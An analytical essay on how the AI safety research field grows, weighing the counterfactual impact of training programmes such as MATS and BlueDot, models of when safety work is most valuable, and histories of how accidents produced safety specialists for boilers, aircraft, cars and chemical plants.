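AI tools may reinforce this, because researchers now use AI models to write code and suggest ideas, and can make faster progress on questions the models handle well. Someone working on a question the models handle badly will look slow and may switch to an easier one. Since most researchers use the same few models, the whole field could shift toward the same questions.

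The machine-learning professor has a related fear that companies might fund only the early part of alignment work. They need alignment methods good enough to make AI useful, but they can sell useful AI long before anyone knows it is safe. He also says it is hard to separate safety from capabilities research when a method makes a model both better behaved and more useful. Some of the growth in safety research might therefore speed up the development that worries people.

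The best reply is that much of this work carries over to more dangerous systems. Shah, who now leads the team responsible for long-term safety at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that researchers can already work on the main underlying problems, including interpretability and how to oversee systems that are better than people at a task. For example, a company needs a way to check code that an AI agent writes faster than anyone can read it, and the same method might later help people supervise a much more capable agent. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, Shah says his team often plans for problems between three months and five years away. This goes well beyond fixing the current product but is far from trying to solve every future problem in advance.

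Shah accepts that methods may stop working once AI is powerful enough to take over, and Wiblin objects that success with today's models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones. The disagreement depends largely on whether AI develops gradually. If each generation is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can find where a method fails while there is still time to fix it. If there is a sudden jump, they would need to have solved some problems beforehand, and no customer would have paid them to do that.

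The security specialists whom the 2026 incidents might attract also tend to favour practical work. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts saw the incidents as a reason for tighter oversight, not panic. Even if these specialists never take up the field's older theoretical questions, they could be very useful because the field is short of people who know how to contain a hostile program.

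Growth in product safety doesn't have to shrink the rest of the field. If 30 of 100 researchers work on theory, and the field grows to 1,000 with only 10% on theory, the number of theorists rises to 100 even though their share falls by two-thirds. The number would fall only if product teams hired away theorists or the few senior people who can train new ones.

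## How many people does deliberate recruitment add?

Field-builders can name people who would probably never have worked on AI safety without their help. Nobody knows how many such people there are, because hardly any programme has compared the people it helped with similar people it turned away.

### The main efforts since 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits Bostrom with being the first to describe alignment as preventive work, separate from the effort to make AI more capable. The book reached some future researchers, including Hobbhahn, but it is much harder to tell whether it enlarged the field as a whole. Publications on AI safety rose markedly from 2015, but machine learning was also advancing quickly, and the only evidence that the book contributed to the rise is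 that the rise came after it.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, including many prominent AI researchers. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Nobody seems to have checked whether the recipients would have done the work without the grants, or whether they continued it after the grants ended. The first safety teams at universities and companies date from about 2016, but the only evidence that the letter contributed to them is that they came later.

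Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding the field at about the same time. In 2016 it gave about $5.5 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. It has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, a publication that gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. A grant that pays a salary has a more direct effect than a book or a letter, but some grantees would have found other donors, and some of the researchers would have done similar work at a university.

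Training programmes came later. AI Safety Camp, apparently the oldest, started in 2018, and MATS first ran in the winter of 2021–22. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) estimates that donors have put at least $70 million into such programmes. The programmes' effects should be the easiest to measure, since their organisers know exactly who applied and who took part.

### How to estimate what a programme changed

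When a fellow gets a job in AI safety, the field grows only if the fellow wouldn't have got there without the programme and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good for the post. Suppose a nonprofit has one vacancy and hires a former fellow who would have stayed in a software job without the fellowship. If the nonprofit would otherwise have hired its second choice, who now goes back to software, the field is no larger than it would have been without the fellowship.

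Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published anything on whether employers would have filled the posts anyway. The closest thing she found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that 15 of its headhunting placements involved candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering. She suggests asking hiring managers who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied.

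Fellows who start organisations are partly an exception, because they create jobs. Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. But Apollo's donors might otherwise have funded another new organisation, so the number of extra jobs could be smaller than the number of people Apollo employs.

#### Asking the alumni

The usual way to estimate the first effect is to ask former participants what they would have done otherwise. This costs little money, but participants can only guess at the answer.

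Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, BlueDot, ARENA and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published data on a comparison group, and every programme that discussed its counterfactual effect relied on participants' own accounts. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had fixed its measures of success before a cohort began, so each could choose whichever measure looked best afterwards.

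#### Comparing people near the cutoff

Most of these programmes score their applicants, so Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the people who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. The two groups should be much alike, because selectors can't rank people precisely. She cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers and later rated them again. The average rating hardly moved, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale.

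With enough applicants, an evaluator can use a regression discontinuity design, which estimates how career outcomes rise with application scores on each side of the admission cutoff and then measures the jump at the cutoff. Suppose that after 18 months, 70% of applicants just above the cutoff work full-time on AI safety, compared with 45% of those just below. By then, the programme has added about 25 people to the field for every 100 it admitted near the cutoff. If the figures after five years are 75% and 70%, most of those 25 would have entered the field anyway, but later.

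Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used the method on a similar programme, an early-career grant for Dutch scientists. Applicants just above the cutoff raised more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it.

A study like this could mostly use existing records, such as application scores and LinkedIn profiles, although programmes would need a lawful basis for reusing applicants' data. The main difficulty is sample size. Many cohorts have fewer than 100 people, and few of those are near the cutoff, so several programmes would have to pool their data. Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship, in which case the study would compare MATS with the next-best programme, and a small difference wouldn't mean that fellowships in general have little effect.

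Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, raised another objection. In a cohort of 15, the best three participants may achieve more than the other 12 combined, and a comparison at the cutoff doesn't measure the programme's effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. Both points seem right. A funder could use the method to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but not whether the programme should exist.

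We could learn more from a randomised trial, and one reader suggested that MATS choose among its strongest applicants by lottery for one round. Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, objected that mentors choose their own fellows, work unpaid and won't accept people they don't want. He also thinks that human-level AI is only a few years away and that a weaker cohort could therefore do lasting harm. Thomas-Walters pointed out that none of these objections applies to a study of past applicants.

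#### Cost per career change

Funders can also divide a programme's cost by the number of careers it changed. The cost is usually known, so the result depends on what counts as a change and how much credit the programme is given. Some evaluators score the expected value of a person's career before and after the programme, then multiply the difference by the share they attribute to it. If the score rises from 2 to 10 and they attribute 10% of the rise to the programme, they credit it with (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8 units.

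These claims can add up to more than the number of people who entered the field. If a student group, a course and a fellowship each spend $10,000 on the same researcher and take full credit for her, each will report one career for $10,000, even though together they spent $30,000 on her.

### What MATS and BlueDot report

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. *MATS alumni impact analysis* gives the results for 72 people, 46% of those eligible. Of these, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or control (methods for keeping an untrustworthy AI system from doing damage), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together they make up 78%, or about 56 people. If everyone who didn't reply had left the field, the true share would be about 36%. The true share is probably much nearer 78%, but we can't tell how near from the survey.

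Respondents' answers about what MATS caused mostly concern publications. 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance. Another 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

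Thirty percent of the alumni would have taken part without any stipend. Thomas-Walters considers this perhaps the most significant result, because people that motivated would probably have found their way into the field anyway. If so, some of the success MATS reports comes from selecting motivated people. But motivation alone doesn't supply a mentor or a reference, and many determined applicants still fail to get jobs. So although the stipend figure shows that these alumni wanted the work, it doesn't show that they could have got it without MATS.

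A programme can also discourage people. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that one respondent came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community and less involved than before.

BlueDot's most informative figures come from an alignment course in 2022, when its founders still worked for a Cambridge effective altruism group. They received 450 applications and offered places to 342 people. They judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they looked up all 342 online, sent them a survey, and counted 123 who worked on it roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

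Of the 105 people, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plans, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course. The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total, which is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 or £7,500 for each of the 20.

| Who counts as the course's effect | People | Cost per person | Share of McAleese's 700 extra FTEs, 2022–2025 |
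|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered after the course | 105 | £1,400 | 15% |
| Only those with no earlier plans to enter | 20 | £7,500 | 3% |

The last column is only a rough guide to scale, since the dates and units differ. The 20 could also be too high, because ChatGPT would have drawn in some of the people with no plans anyway, or too low, because some of the 85 who had plans would never have carried them out. BlueDot could have narrowed the uncertainty by looking up the 108 applicants who received no offer, although they were presumably weaker on average.

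The staff who produced these figures had run the course and needed donors for the next one. Jamie Bernardi, one of the course's two organisers, acknowledged in 2024 that people take such courses because they are already interested, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, now says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but it doesn't define an impactful role or give the number of graduates.

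Outside evaluation is rare and not always very independent. AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* from a firm whose directors, including Yagudin, are alumni of the camp. Holton and Yagudin disclosed this and warned that people who seemed to become much more involved after the camp might have done so anyway. Kidd says Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times, but it hasn't published the results, and a funder has some interest in finding that its past grants worked.

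### Addition and acceleration

Kidd says the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, even if most of them would have arrived eventually. That is a reasonable goal, but it means the program adds fewer extra researchers than it places.

Suppose a fellowship leads an engineer to enter the field in 2027 instead of 2030, and she retires in 2057 either way. The fellowship adds three years to her work in the field, making it 30 years instead of 27. A programme that claimed credit for all 30 would overstate its effect tenfold. The fellowship raises the headcount by one from 2027 to 2029 and doesn't change it after that.

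Recruiting people who would never have entered the field adds far more researchers than bringing forward people who would have entered anyway. If programmes bring 100 people a year into the field three years early, the headcount grows faster for the first three years and then returns to its old pace. The field stays 300 people larger than it would have been for as long as the programmes run. If the programmes instead recruited 100 people a year who would never have entered, and all of them stayed for 30 years, the field would eventually be 3,000 people larger.

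BlueDot says the 85 people who already had plans found good roles sooner with the course's help, but it doesn't say how much sooner. If each found a role a year sooner, the course added 85 researcher-years. The other 20 people would add 200 researcher-years if each stayed for a decade.

### Why early years may be worth more

Three years of work may be worth more now than at the end of a career. But in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave one strong reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. People know little about a distant danger, so early research may address the wrong problem or duplicate what others would do later with better tools. He thought it plausible that early research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

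Other kinds of work are better done early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. A person who trains early has longer to use the skills. Some research has to proceed in stages, so adding many people late can't replace an early start. Above all, recruits can recruit others. Ord thought that until the people who are easiest to interest have joined, an early hour spent building a movement could well yield a hundred hours of work later on. He added that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

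When Ord was writing, surveyed experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 or 2050. His case for recruiting before doing research depends on having decades before such AI arrives. Someone who expects dangerous AI within five years has little time to benefit from recruits who recruit others.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gives a reason to value early research in itself. Nobody knows when the danger will come. Work done now helps whenever it comes, while work done in ten years helps only if it comes late. And if it comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each person's work matters more.

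He assumes that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work put into it, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The value of one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done before the deadline.

Cotton-Barratt used this to compare work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years ("later"):

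value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (later total work ÷ soon total work)

The middle term allows for nearsightedness, since people can see more clearly what a near problem requires. The median estimates from colleagues at his institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, and their product is 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on the near problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though his colleagues thought the near problem much less likely to arise.

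His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today is still a 1% increase when the deadline comes. That removes much of the advantage of the problem that comes soon, and the ratio falls to about 0.66. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. The estimates also varied so much that using one person's figures could reverse another's conclusion.

The same reasoning changes how much an accelerated career is worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives in three years and an 80% chance that it arrives in 12. The field will have done 3,000 researcher-years of work before it arrives in the first case and 30,000 in the second. Suppose also that two recruits start now, one who would otherwise never have entered the field and one who would have started in three years.

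The first recruit adds three or 12 years of work before the deadline, or 10.2 on average. The second adds three in either case, which is 29% as much. Dividing by the total work in each case gives:

- never would have entered: 0.2 × 3/3,000 + 0.8 × 12/30,000 = 0.00052
- would have entered later: 0.2 × 3/3,000 + 0.8 × 3/30,000 = 0.00028

On these invented figures, getting someone into the field three years earlier is worth 54% as much as adding someone new, compared with 10% when measured over a 30-year career. This is the best defence of programmes that mostly recruit people who would have joined later anyway. It assumes that newcomers are as useful as experienced researchers from the start. If the danger comes early and newcomers spend their first two years learning and taking up a mentor's time, acceleration is worth less than this estimate.

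*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that donors should probably spend more now.

### What funders achieved in other fields

There is little evidence on individual programmes, so it may help to look at the history of other young fields. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) examines several of them for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how to build up research on risks from AI.

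| Field | What funders did | What followed | His view of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | spent $10–20 million on research centres, scholars and teaching | required in 84% of US medical schools by 1984, none in 1972 | probably much slower without donors, but hard to know |
| Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology | kept small groups of advocates going | decades of slow growth | perhaps hostility from scientists, perhaps implausible claims |
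| Neoliberal economics | supported academics and think tanks for decades | dominant in the US and UK by 1980 | luck, and ideas that suited wealthy backers |
| Conservative legal movement | paid for law school centres, seminars and student networks | 40% of federal judges had attended one programme's seminars by 1990 | funders learned from their mistakes |
| US geriatrics | one foundation made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012 | more training and research | little doubt that growth would have been much slower |
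| US environmentalism | gave new organisations their first money | public concern soared in the late 1960s | mostly grassroots |

Muehlhauser concluded that the obvious methods of growing a field, such as fellowships, conferences, courses and professorships, often work. He was much less sure how often the growth depended on them. He looked closely only at bioethics, and said his impressions of the other fields were even more likely to be mistaken. He also drew candidate cases partly from collections of philanthropic success stories. These collections are unlikely to include donors who paid for fellowships in a field that never grew, so the cases can't show how often the obvious methods fail.

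Bioethics is closer to a test, because new medical technology raised the same moral problems in the United States and Europe. In the United States, the medical profession had largely stopped making authoritative statements on ethics, and philosophers and theologians with foundation money took over the subject. European medical societies kept their authority, and bioethicists there remained marginal, according to Baker, a historian whom Muehlhauser quotes. American donors seem to have succeeded because the medical profession had left a gap. AI safety donors may have had a similar advantage when most machine-learning researchers ignored safety.

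Interest in a cause can grow quickly without a plan, as it did with environmentalism. Between 1965 and 1970, the share of Americans who named air and water pollution among the problems that most needed government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Large donors had little to do with most of the 12,000 or so local events on the first Earth Day. But donors had given early funding to nearly all the new environmental organisations, which could then turn public concern into lobbying and lawsuits.

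### Objections to recruiting

Some recruits end up making AI more capable. In the 2024 figures, one of 72 MATS alumni said they worked on capabilities. Two more told MATS so after it had compiled the statistics, which would make it three of 74. People who had left safety were also probably less likely to reply. The rate still seems low, and defenders of MATS argue that even a high rate would be acceptable. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The number of capabilities researchers grows by 5% and the number of safety researchers by 50%, so the ratio between them improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

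The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that all researchers are equally influential, and a few have much more influence than the rest. Musk publicly recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014 and helped found OpenAI the next year. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Nobody can show that OpenAI would have failed without the warnings or the money, but if they helped it even slightly, their effect on capabilities could outweigh the effect of hundreds of ordinary careers. Kidd notes that people in the field still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety.

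Advocacy can also turn scientists against a field. The early promoters of cryonics and nanotechnology appealed to the public before they had done much technical work, and they disparaged researchers in neighboring fields, who then excluded them. Cryobiologists blocked cryonicists from their professional society and threatened to boycott a supplier of storage vessels, by one cryonicist's account. Muehlhauser stresses that both fields might have stayed small anyway because their central claims were doubtful.

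Academics' former disdain for AI safety was a milder version of this problem. According to Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some established researchers find the people on LessWrong absurdly overconfident. But the field has recovered, which cryonics never did. Saphra calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and says there is no shortage of students. More capable AI helped, and the 2015 letter had already given respectable researchers something they could sign. Early advocacy may have kept some academics out of the field for a few years, but apparently not permanently.

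The objection about ideas is harder to answer. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the field's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this field. The same community brings in newcomers, teaches them what matters and judges their work, and its members then carry its views into companies, universities and government.

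Transformer's article makes a similar case, based on interviews. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the training, and researchers, grantmakers and company staff in the Bay Area are often friends or partners. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in one branch of interpretability "misguided" and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. Academics who study language processing complain that trainees in that branch ignore their conferences and rediscover old methods.

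Weak outside checking would make such mistakes last longer. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. This was a small pilot in which he classified the papers alone, and without a comparable figure for the rest of machine learning, it can't show that alignment is worse.

Researchers defend the closeness by saying it saves time. Hobbhahn says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, finds it far easier to hire someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Forum discussions are often quick and detailed, while academic reviewers are so overworked that some have chatbots do their reviews.

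Speed is a poor reason to recruit from within the AI safety community, because its members are the people most likely to have entered the field without help. A programme that recruited elsewhere would probably place a smaller share of its participants in AI safety jobs, but more of those it placed would be people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

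## When did accidents produce safety specialists?

Boilers, aircraft, cars and chemical plants all killed people before anyone worked mainly on making them safer. The gap was about seven years for aircraft and about half a century for factory boilers and cars. People knew about the deaths throughout, so knowing about a danger doesn't by itself create jobs for specialists.

Four dates make the technologies easier to compare: when each came into wide use, when it first caused well-known deaths, when someone first employed people mainly to work on its safety, and when the first lasting institution, journal or society devoted to that work appeared. An engineer who designs a stronger boiler as part of an ordinary job doesn't count as a specialist, and neither does a professor who studies explosions for a few years and then returns to other research.

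| Technology | Wide use | First well-known deaths | First specialists | First lasting body | Who paid the first specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory boilers, Britain | 1840s | 1803 | 1855 | Manchester boiler owners' association, 1855 | boiler owners |
| Steamboats, US | 1820s | 1824 | 1852 | federal Steamboat Inspection Service, 1852 | the state |
| Aircraft | 1914–18 | 1908 | 1915 | Britain's Accidents Investigation Branch, 1915 | the armed forces |
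| Cars, US | 1910s | 1899 | early 1950s | a medical society for crash injuries, 1957 | mainly the state, through a university |
| Chemical plants | 1910s | 1921 | 1960s | Center for Chemical Process Safety, 1985 | manufacturers |

Some of these dates depend on which accidents and which specialists one counts. Steamboats had killed people before 1824, and American cities employed traffic engineers long before anyone specialised in how crashes injure people. Chemical companies had staff for ordinary workplace injuries decades before they had specialists in explosions and leaks.

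### Steam boilers

James Watt saw the danger of high-pressure steam early. According to Shields in *Safety Engineering*, he refused to build high-pressure engines, and when Richard Trevithick began experimenting with them, Watt and his business partner petitioned Parliament to outlaw them. Watt sold low-pressure engines that Trevithick's would compete with, so he also had a commercial interest in the ban.

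Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. The new ones worked above 30, and some users put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure further. Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, gives 3 recorded deaths from boiler explosions on land for 1800–09, 209 for the 1840s and 710 for the 1860s. The early figures are certainly too low, but from about 1840 deaths also rose faster than the horsepower of Britain's stationary engines.

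#### The American investigation

In 1824 an explosion on the steamboat *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour. Congress discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines but had almost no information about them and dropped the idea, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Six years later the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis and killed about 60. This time the House of Representatives ordered an inquiry, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) write in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

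Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor, led the experiments from 1831 to 1836, and his team blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler could split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that pumping water into an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, contrary to the belief that the water flashed into steam at enormous pressure. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it. The grant covered the project but did not fund any permanent jobs.

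In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and Congress passed its first safety law that year. Judges appointed the inspectors, who earned $5 a visit from the boat's owner and had no criteria for failing a boiler. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. In August 1852 Congress replaced this system with an inspector of hulls and an inspector of boilers in each of 25 customs districts, or about 50 local posts. The inspectors had to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working limit. The government now paid for the inspections, as western boat owners had wanted.

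Steamboats were already becoming much safer by then. The figures in Langlois and colleagues' paper imply that explosions killed 30 people on the western rivers in 1825, or 0.60 per million miles travelled by passengers and crew. In 1852 explosions killed 238, or 0.12 per million miles. The risk per mile had fallen by four-fifths, but the total distance people travelled had grown fortyfold, so about eight times as many died. The public could see the deaths, but nobody then had the mileage data to calculate the risk per mile.

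Langlois and colleagues also estimated the laws' effects, allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. They found no effect from the 1838 law. After the 1852 law, there were about 65% fewer explosions per mile than their model predicted without it. The estimate rests on only 36 annual figures, and better gauges and pumps had spread just before the law. They still found an effect, though a weaker one, when they moved the law's assumed start date to 1854 or 1856.

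The new safety officials also made mistakes. By 1855 the Treasury had put the Evans Patent Safety Guard, a device meant to warn of dangerous boiler conditions, on hundreds of steamboats. Bernhardt (2008) recounts in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* that engineers on the boats called it "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery. The guard apparently didn't work well, and the engineers' resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

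#### Private inspectors in Britain

British boiler owners paid for inspectors partly to avoid government inspection. William Fairbairn, a well-known engineer who gave evidence at inquests, began arguing for regular inspection in 1851. He and his supporters invited 635 steam users to join an association, and 271 had enrolled by the time it opened in Manchester in 1855. They paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Fairbairn said openly that one purpose was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection." Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association* describes the association as Britain's first boiler inspection authority.

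The association's inspectors only gave advice, and at first it paid nothing if an inspected boiler burst. In 1859, insurance companies began to offer both inspection and cover, which took much of the association's business and gave specialists more than one possible employer. Robert Longridge, the association's first chief inspector, left in 1858, according to Grace's Guide's *Manchester Boiler Association*, and was writing an insurance company's annual reports by 1871.

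Insurers had little financial reason to prevent explosions. There were at least 48 explosions in 1863, and witnesses in 1870 estimated that Britain had 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. At the lower figure, a boiler had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of exploding in a year. Many owners bought only about £100 of cover, so preventing every explosion would have saved the insurer about a shilling a year on such a policy, while the association charged 30 shillings for its service. A policy would have had to cover about £3,000 of damage for prevention to save the insurer 30 shillings. Bartrip found that owners often bought small policies just to get a cheap inspection, and that insurers sometimes didn't inspect.

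Courts put little pressure on owners either. An injured worker usually lost if a fellow worker's mistake had caused the accident, and few workers could afford to sue. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary inquiry in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion." An engineer told the same inquiry that he knew of no case against a steam user under the 1846 law meant to compensate the families of people killed.

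By 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, probably those of the more careful owners. Bills for compulsory inspection failed in 1869 and 1870. A parliamentary committee, whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee, then rejected compulsory inspection. Trade unions campaigned from 1875 for boiler operators to be tested, but the Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for inquiries after explosions. Deaths were already falling by then, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 31 in 1882–85. Bartrip lists stronger steel, better construction and private inspection among the possible reasons.

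#### Insurers and codes in America

In Hartford, Connecticut, a group of young businessmen began discussing boiler explosions in 1857 and came to favour combining insurance with inspection. They founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and more than 1,800 people died. The company, now known as HSB, describes itself in its published history as the first American company devoted primarily to industrial safety. The disaster may have helped the founders sell the idea, but they had already been working on it for years.

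A national engineering code took much longer. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), but these scattered explosions did not lead to a code. In March 1905 a boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot through three floors and the roof, and 58 people died. According to ASME's *Engineering History*, this disaster prompted Massachusetts to set up a board that published boiler rules in 1908. ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published a code in 1915, which most states later wrote into law.

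Early safety specialists were experts in one kind of machine. Rae (2017) observes in *Historical Questions*, a post to a safety mailing list, that nineteenth-century accident reports discuss valves, training and supervision, but not the general practice of identifying hazards and assessing risks. A wider profession was forming by 1911, when insurance inspectors in New York founded what became the American Society of Safety Engineers.

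### Aviation

Thomas Selfridge, an American army officer, died in September 1908 when an aircraft flown by Orville Wright crashed at Fort Myer, Virginia. Britain's first crash investigators were volunteers from the Royal Aero Club, who examined a fatal accident at Brooklands in 1912. In 1915 the Royal Flying Corps appointed Captain George Cockburn its inspector of accidents. The branch he started is now the Air Accidents Investigation Branch.

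The armed forces had reason to pay because they owned the aircraft, trained the pilots, and needed both in wartime. A factory owner could replace a dead worker cheaply, but an air force had to spend months training a new pilot.

Airlines had a different reason, which was that frightened passengers wouldn't buy tickets. In the 1920s leaders of the American aviation industry asked for federal regulation because they believed the business couldn't grow without it. Under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, the government licensed pilots, certified aircraft and investigated crashes.

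Insurers also employed specialists. Jerome Lederer, an engineer who had worked for the air mail service, joined an aviation insurance company in 1929 to help reduce its losses. He later ran the safety bureau of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a federal agency, and in 1947 he organised the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that spreads safety information among airlines. Like Longridge with boilers, he built a career by moving between employers who had different reasons for wanting fewer accidents.

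Later disasters enlarged and reorganised an existing profession. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. In 1958, more than forty years after Cockburn's appointment, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration.

### Cars

Cars usually killed one or two people at a time, and the manufacturer had already been paid for the vehicle. In 1899 an electric taxi in New York hit Henry Bliss, the first American known to have died after being struck by a car. By 1929 about 30,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. Safety campaigns focused on careless drivers and badly designed roads, so manufacturers had little reason to study how their cars injured the people inside them.

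Hugh DeHaven survived a mid-air collision as a trainee pilot in 1917 and wondered why some people lived through violent crashes. In 1942 he started a research project on crash injuries at Cornell University's medical college, beginning with light aircraft. The work expanded to cars in the early 1950s, with money from the armed forces and the Public Health Service, and later from Ford and Chrysler. The armed forces paid partly to protect their own staff. John Paul Stapp, an air force doctor known for riding rocket sleds to test the limits of the body, argued that car crashes were killing too many airmen. In 1955 he held a conference on the subject, which became an annual event.

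The researchers showed that crashes did less harm if doors stayed shut and people stayed in their seats. Ford advertised safety features on its 1956 models, including stronger door latches and optional seat belts. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety didn't sell.

Driving had become safer per mile even without federal standards, much as steamboat travel had. Langlois and colleagues reproduce National Safety Council figures showing that deaths per million vehicle miles fell from 0.182 in 1923–27 to 0.060 in 1957. The rate then fell only 8% more by 1967. People were also driving more, and annual deaths rose from about 36,000 in 1961 to about 51,000 in 1966.

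In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of selling dangerous designs they knew how to improve. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised before a Senate subcommittee. That September President Johnson signed two laws, one requiring federal safety standards for vehicles and the other requiring states to run highway safety programmes. William Haddon, a doctor who had studied injuries for years, became the first head of the new federal safety agency.

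The death rate per mile fell by 39% between 1967 and 1977, partly because of the laws and partly because of better roads and the lower national speed limit of 1974. The laws also gave safety specialists a permanent public employer and meant that manufacturers had to hire people who could meet the standards. The first specialists had already been at work for more than a decade when Nader used their findings.

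### Chemical plants

In 1921 a fertiliser store exploded at Oppau in Germany and killed more than 500 people. For decades afterwards, safety staff at chemical companies worked mostly on everyday injuries. Process safety is a separate job that deals with fires, explosions and toxic leaks caused by the industrial process itself. A plant can have very few injuries for years while a major accident becomes more likely.

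In the 1960s, companies built much larger plants that held large amounts of flammable material. ICI, a British chemical company, had several serious fires. Its engineers developed a method of checking a plant's design pipe by pipe, asking what would happen if, for example, there was no flow or too much pressure. In 1968 the company made Trevor Kletz, an experienced production manager, a full-time technical safety adviser. ICI had reason to pay for safety work before any campaign or new law required it, because it stood to lose its own plants.

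In June 1974 an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 workers. The plant's staff had installed a temporary pipe to bypass a cracked reactor without designing it properly, and it gave way. The post of works engineer was vacant, and nobody on site had the expertise to recognise the danger. The government then set up an expert committee on major industrial hazards. Parliament was already considering a general law on safety at work, so the explosion didn't prompt that law.

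In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The following year the American Institute of Chemical Engineers founded the Center for Chemical Process Safety with money from chemical companies. The companies had just seen one accident threaten Union Carbide's survival, and they could also expect lawsuits and stricter laws. These motives are hard to separate because they all followed from the same disaster.

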